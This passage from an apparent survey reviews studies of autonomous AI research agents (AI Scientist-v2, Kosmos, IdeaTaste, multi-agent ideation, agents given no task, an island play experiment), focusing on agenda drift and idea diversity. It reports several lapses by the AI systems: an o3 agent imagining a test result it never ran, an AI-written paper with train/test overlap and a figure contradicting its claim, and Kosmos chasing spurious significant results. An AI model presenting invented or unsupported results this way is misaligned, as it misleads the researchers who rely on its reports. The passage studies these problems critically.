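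The new version explores a tree of experiments for each idea. A language model writes several scripts in parallel, and each script can lead to revised versions. The experiments go through four stages: a first prototype, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. The system uses a best-first rule to pick which working script to develop further, and a language model judges the scripts by their results, how training progressed and the quality of the plots. At the end of each stage, only the best script goes on to the next.

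Results now influence which experiment comes next, but only within a single idea. The selection rule resembles the greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine more than it resembles novelty search. The system sometimes returns to a script that crashed in order to fix it, but nothing in the rule particularly favors returning to one that ran and gave poor results. Yamada and colleagues do not report how this rule compares with one that keeps a wider range of experiments.

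### The workshop experiment

To test the system, Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' agreement. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", focuses on negative results and received 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some might be machine-written, but not which ones. One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, which placed it in roughly the top 45% and above the acceptance threshold. The other two did not reach the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper before publication, as they had arranged in advance.

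Yamada and colleagues note that workshops typically accept 60–80% of submissions, while leading conferences accept 20–30%. At the workshop rate, about two of three ordinary papers would get in on average. One success in three is slightly below that, but three papers are too few to establish a rate.

People also made many of the choices. They first gave the system the workshop's theme, and it produced about twenty ideas on core topics in machine learning. They wanted more applied ideas, so they changed the prompt to ask about areas such as finance, psychology and agriculture, and the system produced about twenty more. They picked three of the roughly forty ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the manuscript they considered best for each.

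Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They stress that nobody edited the ideas, code or text, and that they wanted to find out whether the system could produce even one paper that passes review. That is a reasonable aim, but the result can't show how often the system succeeds, and they do not report how many manuscripts they chose from. If each had a 10% chance of being good enough, the chance of at least one good manuscript among ten would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, though someone would still have to recognise it.

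The experiment also provides little evidence of where the system would have gone by itself. The largest change of direction, from core machine learning to applied problems, came from a new prompt. This was a human decision, like the switch from iron armour to wooden poles in VoyagerVision, and so not agenda drift.

### What the accepted paper tested

The accepted paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. To improve this, the system proposed penalising large changes in a network's internal representation from one step of the input to the next. In tests on made-up arithmetic expressions, the penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made results worse. Most venues would have counted this against the paper, but the workshop invited disappointing results.

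The original plan included two standard tests of compositional generalisation, a translation task, questions about geography and a comparison with other methods. The accepted paper is on the same topic but reports only the arithmetic experiments, mainly on one type of network.

Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%. If this means that 57% of the test examples also appeared in training, a network could answer more than half of them from memory. That is a serious fault in a study of how networks handle new combinations. The team also found a figure that contradicted the paper's claim about which of two networks did better.

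The manuscript was also unclear about where the system applied the penalty. Yamada and colleagues warn that readers might think it acted on the network's hidden states, which carry information from one step to the next, when it acted on the representations of the input. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake and praised the idea of "squeezing the hidden representations". That score, the paper's highest, was therefore partly for an experiment the system had not run. The human reviewers had the same difficulty as the automated one because they judged a description of the work without checking it against the code.

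The 2026 journal paper, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, covers this whole line of work. Dharna and colleagues cite it together with the 2025 report when they write that one of the system's papers was accepted at a workshop. Both sources appear to describe the same accepted manuscript, so they count as one success. The template-free mode in the journal paper gives the system more freedom in how it investigates a topic, but in the workshop experiment people still supplied the theme and chose which ideas to pursue.

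## Kosmos, idea-generation studies and agents given no task

People gave the AI Scientist-v2 a theme for its workshop papers and then chose among its ideas. Other work from 2025 and 2026 gave language models either more direction or much less. Kosmos receives a research objective and a dataset. Models in idea-generation studies receive only a field or a topic, and in a few other experiments models receive no task at all.

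### Kosmos and its shared record

Kosmos, built by Edison Scientific, analyses data that scientists have already collected. A scientist supplies the objective and the dataset, and the system works for up to 12 hours without further guidance. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) report that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers over about 200 rollouts, which are separate sessions in which an agent carries out one task. Most rollouts analyse data, and 36 search the literature.

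A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so no single session could hold all this material. Kosmos's agents instead share a structured record, which its developers call a world model. In each cycle, the system runs up to ten tasks and adds a summary of each result to the record. It then uses the record as an archive from which to propose the next tasks, so the outer loop is closed.

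In one run, Kosmos's results changed what it investigated next. The objective was to explain why neurons in the brain's entorhinal cortex are especially vulnerable in ageing. Using data from mice, Kosmos compared gene activity in these neurons with that in more resilient ones. The gene Atp10a stood out, and a literature search identified it as a flippase, one of a family of genes that help keep certain molecules on the inner side of a cell's membrane. Atp10a became less active with age, so Kosmos checked whether other flippases made up for the loss. They did not, because nine of them had declined too. Kosmos then proposed that the ageing neurons expose a molecule that prompts the brain's immune cells to consume them.

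Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's data, though the changes were smaller. The evidence is about gene activity, so it is still an inference that the neurons are consumed. A failed hypothesis led to the main finding, but every step stayed on the topic the scientist had set. The developers chose this run as one of seven to present.

The developers credit the world model with keeping Kosmos on its objective, noting that it runs for about eight times as many iterations as earlier systems. Those systems also differ from Kosmos in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the world model contributes.

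### Significant but irrelevant findings

Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to verify 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The experts supported 47 of 55 statements based on data analysis (85.5%), 23 of 28 based on the literature (82.1%), and 11 of 19 that interpreted or combined results (57.9%). The last sample is very small, but the difference still matters for the agenda because a mistaken interpretation in the record can misdirect later cycles.

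Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistical significance with scientific value. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A system that runs many tests will therefore get some significant results by chance. In 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

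One of the seven presented discoveries may contain an example. Kosmos was trying to explain how a genetic variant lowers the risk of diabetes. It searched several databases for links between five nearby genes and 12 regulatory proteins. One protein, ATF3, passed the 5% significance threshold (p = 0.042), and Kosmos made it part of the explanation. Unless that p-value was already corrected for the number of comparisons, the link could easily be a coincidence. Mitchener and colleagues cite independent evidence for the role of one of the genes, but not for ATF3's.

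In *Kosmos*, the company's announcement of the system, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) write that it often chases "statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings" and that this is more likely in longer runs. The admission is credible because the company was selling runs at $200 each and so had a reason to play the problem down.

Irrelevant findings complicate the claim that longer Kosmos runs are worth more. Seven academic groups judged the output after 5, 10 and 20 cycles, and Mitchener and colleagues report that the number of valuable findings grew linearly. The groups estimated that the work from 20 cycles would have taken them 6.14 months on average, roughly double the figure for 5 cycles. By these estimates, the first five cycles did about three months of work and the next fifteen about three more, so the rate fell from 0.6 months per cycle to 0.2. Rodriques and Hinks expect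 that the value of a run might eventually fall as it gets longer. That could happen even if valuable findings keep growing linearly, because irrelevant ones can accumulate faster.

This is agenda drift, but a monitor that measures distance from the initial goal would probably miss it, because a run that follows a spurious correlation between two genes is still studying the same neurons. Scientists can't intervene during a run, so the developers often run Kosmos several times on one objective to see which directions it takes.

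### Comparing proposals with later human papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let six language models choose their own research questions. Agents searched a collection of literature from four areas of computing, up to the end of 2025, and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The team compared these with papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026. Some agents were given only the area. Others also received a topic, a map of the area's most common tasks and methods, or access to other agents' proposals.

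To compare ideas, a language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For every human paper, the team retrieved the five most similar proposals, and another model judged whether any of them agreed with the paper under each heading. Rare agreements count for more. The weight of heading *i* is

*wᵢ* = −log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of human papers that match another human paper under that heading. A paper's score is the total weight of its matched headings divided by the total weight of all five.

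Suppose half of human papers match another on type and on motivation, a quarter on the problem, and one in sixteen on the approach and on the plan. The weights are then 1 each for type and motivation, 2 for the problem, and 4 each for the approach and the plan, for a total of 12. A paper scores 4/12, or 33%, if the proposals match it on type, problem and motivation, or if they match it only on the approach.

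By this measure, human papers matched one another at rates of 10.5% to 13.9%, depending on the area. The agents' rate averaged only about 18% of the human rate. Each set had 300 proposals, far fewer than the number of human papers, but the gap remained when the team generated as many proposals as papers.

For two of the models, the table gives the share of human papers matched under four of the headings. The figures are simple averages over the four areas and, for the agents, over the four kinds of briefing.

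| Source of the match | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human papers | 24.3% | 35.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.4% | 12.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Both models matched the problems and motivations of human papers far more often than their approaches and plans. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can find the directions a community works on but not the concrete approaches it takes. The table only partly supports this, because human papers also match one another much more often on problems than on approaches. In every category, Llama 4 Scout matched human papers between a quarter and a third as often as they matched one another. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further behind this human rate on approaches and plans.

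### Whether unmatched ideas are worse

A proposal that resembles no human paper may be a bad idea or a good one that nobody has tried. Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 human papers without telling them which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average overall score was 49.5 for the papers, 39.2 for proposals that matched a human paper, and 37.9 for proposals that didn't. The difference between the two groups of proposals was larger for expected success, where those with a match averaged 54.2 and those without averaged 46.6.

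The team takes this as a sign that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. That conclusion depends heavily on reviewers' ability to predict success, and Lehman and Stanley argue that people predict it badly for ambitious work. The human papers also had an advantage, since their authors had usually tried the idea before publishing. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals came from a machine, so many of the ratings were not effectively blind.

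Comparing the models suggests that resemblance to human work is a poor measure of an idea's quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings, averaging 22.5 overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but averaged 46.9, and it scored higher than the human papers on soundness and contribution.

A clearer weakness is that the proposals resembled one another. Given only the area of automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote proposals covering 36 different tasks, while the same number of human papers covered 200. With assigned topics and access to other agents' proposals, it covered 192, so it could evidently write about many more tasks than it chose on its own.

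Two printed examples suggest what this sameness looks like in the methods. In one, a network has many specialised parts, called experts, which don't all fit in fast memory. The human researchers retrained the network to reuse experts it had recently loaded. One proposal instead left the network unchanged and added a program to predict which experts it would need. In the other, a proposal also left the network unchanged and added components around it. The designs from Meta Agent Search also tended to add steps around a fixed model, although there the people who designed the search had kept the model fixed.

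Ideas repeat less when the prompts differ more. In a pilot experiment in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small Claude model suggested one research direction for each of 24 researchers, based on their biographies and publication titles. The 24 suggestions formed 22 distinct groups. Both repeated ideas were about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis.

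### Discussion groups and the Vendi score

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several agents with different roles produce more varied ideas than one. The agents in each group took turns discussing a research topic, and an editor agent then wrote a proposal. Most of the experiments used DeepSeek-V3 for every role. Each type of group held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, producing 1,000 proposals per type.

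Their main measure was the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a collection contains. It starts with a grid, *K*, that holds the similarity of every pair of items, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the grid by the number of items *n* and calculating its eigenvalues λᵢ gives a set of numbers that add up to 1. They describe how the collection divides among independent themes. The score is

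exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

Suppose a system proposes three gliders, two with the same wide wings and one that returns to the thrower. The first two have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the third. The eigenvalues of *K*/3 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is about 1.89, slightly less than two different ideas. Three identical gliders would score 1, and three unrelated ones 3. If the first two were only partly alike, with a similarity of 0.6, the score would be about 2.64.

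The calculation resembles the entropy of the ACES archive but uses similarities instead of labels, so a false label can't inflate the score directly. The score doesn't measure whether an unusual idea is good. Five experts compared pairs of proposal sets, and the score matched their judgment of which set was more varied in 87% of cases.

Groups of early-career researchers without a leader produced the most varied proposals, scoring 8.08 for diversity. Groups of experts from different disciplines produced the least varied, scoring 4.65. Proposals from groups with a senior leader or without defined roles were also similar to one another, while groups that mixed senior and junior researchers produced more varied ones. The interdisciplinary groups received slightly higher marks for quality than the junior ones (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10), but DeepSeek-V3 awarded the marks, so it was largely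 judging its own work.

Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the combination of expertise and hierarchy rather than to seniority alone, because senior roles produced more variety than junior ones when everyone took part as equals. The same model played every role, so the "experts" knew nothing more than the "juniors", and the differences came from the prompts and the order of discussion.

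Larger groups produced only slightly more varied ideas. The Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell from 1.03 per agent in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, so the total score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Having each agent write down ideas before the discussion produced more variety at the start.

Within each discussion, ideas became more varied from round to round, but separate discussions ended up with similar ideas. Someone who followed only one group would have missed this similarity. The AI Scientist's runs had also produced overlapping ideas, even with different models.

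Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to how the agents interact and not to the model, which is probably too strong. In their own tests, GPT-5.1 tended to stay in the same narrow region whatever roles and discussion format they tried, so the model evidently limits the range of ideas too.

### What agents did without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed even the topic. He gave agents a memory, a way to send messages to a human operator, and a prompt telling them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each agent worked in cycles, and its last output in one cycle became its input for the next. He tested six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The 18 runs fell into three groups:

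| Activity | Runs | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) | An algorithm inspired by ants |
| Experimenting on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) | Predicting its own next action |
| Writing about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) | Identity and the Ship of Theseus |

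The ant project's change of direction resembled research. An agent using o3 began with an outline of how ants find food by following scent trails, a method that some search algorithms imitate. It then proposed a second, repellent scent to mark bad routes, worked out equations for it and wrote a program to test it. But the agent couldn't run code, so it imagined the test result. The loop fed the model's own text back to it without any outside evidence, so nothing could show that the idea was wrong.

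The agents wrote mostly about familiar subjects. Besides ants and the Ship of Theseus, these included Gödel's theorems, the Game of Life and theories of consciousness, all of which appear often in popular writing about minds and complexity. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training. The prompt may also have led the agents to write about themselves, since it described them as existing in cycles and gave them no other subject. The operator's replies also influenced some runs.

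In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) created four folders of realistic public-service records, such as the proposals and budget for a city's spending vote, and included problems that agents could solve. They then gave ten models open instructions such as "Do what you want." In 80.3% of 1,800 runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it ran out of turns or time. A file or a self-chosen task appeared in 18.7% of runs, hardly more than the 16.0% in a nearly empty folder. When the researchers instead asked for a short summary, 86.0% of runs produced something.

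The agents mostly read files, and they often reread the same ones. In one typical run, Llama 3.1 spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folders. It also created four empty folders and wrote the same kind of placeholder file three times. A model called Apertus produced something in 90% of its runs, but about half of its runs ended with only boilerplate.

These agents did not drift towards anything. However, most of the models were small or old by 2026 standards, and the agents had no way to ask a person what to do. In about a third of the open-ended runs, they said they needed an instruction. Waiting for one may be sensible when an agent is working in a folder of public records, so the results are weak evidence of what the same models would do if someone clearly invited them to explore.

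### Thirty hours on an island

A newer model behaved very differently in a setting designed for exploration. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed 13 agents using Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent spent 30 hours there without a task. The island and the model's context reset every hour, but the agent kept the notes and programs it had written. The prompt still gave some direction by describing the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring.

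The agents built towers, climbed hills, arranged cubes into pictures and tested how thrown objects move. One used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. These are familiar human pastimes, although the island was new to the model.

Some agents also settled into a routine. Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it checked its list of earlier figures and chose something missing, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. This kept it from drawing the same figure twice, but it still spent nearly all its time on figures. Cloos and colleagues count the routine as repetition with variation, one of the signs of play. An observer who wanted discoveries about the island might call it agenda drift.

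The researchers then tested whether the free time had been useful. They gave the experienced agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 new agents whose notes were empty. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the new agents. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. On a third goal, building the tallest tower, the two groups did about equally well.

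The fourth goal was to throw a block onto the highest point without climbing any platform. A full-strength throw from the ground falls short. During their free time, six agents had discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher, which the simulator's designers had not known. When the researchers erased this technique from one agent's notes, the time that agent took to complete the task rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

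This is the closest any of the studies here comes to demonstrating a stepping stone. The agents found the technique before anyone gave them the goal, the designers could not have put it in a curriculum, and removing it made the later result worse. However, the goal still involved throwing a block on the same island, so the technique was fairly similar to what it later made possible.

The comparison also lacks a control group that spent 30 hours on assigned tasks. The new agents had no experience, so the result shows that 30 hours on the island helped, but not that free exploration helped more than assigned tasks would have. Cloos and colleagues could test this by adding such a group, then giving it and the free explorers goals that neither had seen.

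Notes from free exploration can also do harm. Agent 7 had wrongly noted that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built a taller tower than before after the researchers erased that belief. Agent 12 never recorded how to jump onto a platform and never reached one, in its free time or during the tests. Its long series of drawings may have kept it from learning to climb, or it may have kept drawing because it couldn't climb.

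### Strange or familiar directions

Most of the departures in these studies were towards familiar activities and topics. Agents without a task reread files, wrote about well-known puzzles or drew hearts and stars, and proposals without an assigned topic clustered around a few tasks. Kosmos is a partial exception, since Mitchener and colleagues report that it tends to invent unorthodox measures that are hard to interpret. But it also does something familiar when it pursues significant correlations, because it applies a standard test of importance where that test is not enough.

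Ideas that are familiar to a model may not be familiar to researchers in the field. The proposals in *IdeaTaste* rarely used the same approaches as human papers, but many shared ideas with one another. Measuring only how much they differed from human work could therefore make them seem more exploratory than they were.

If systems usually drifted towards strange outputs, the stepping-stone argument would be a reason to tolerate much of that drift. The main difficulty would be deciding which strange outputs to keep.

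Drift towards the familiar creates a different problem. Lehman and Stanley recommend keeping whatever is new, but an archive can't keep unusual items that the system never proposes. Removing the goal produced few of them here or in the Picbreeder rebuild. This doesn't refute the argument, which is about what to do with novel items once a search has produced them. But a designer who wants stepping stones from a language model probably has to leave the goal open and also supply some variety, for example by assigning different topics.
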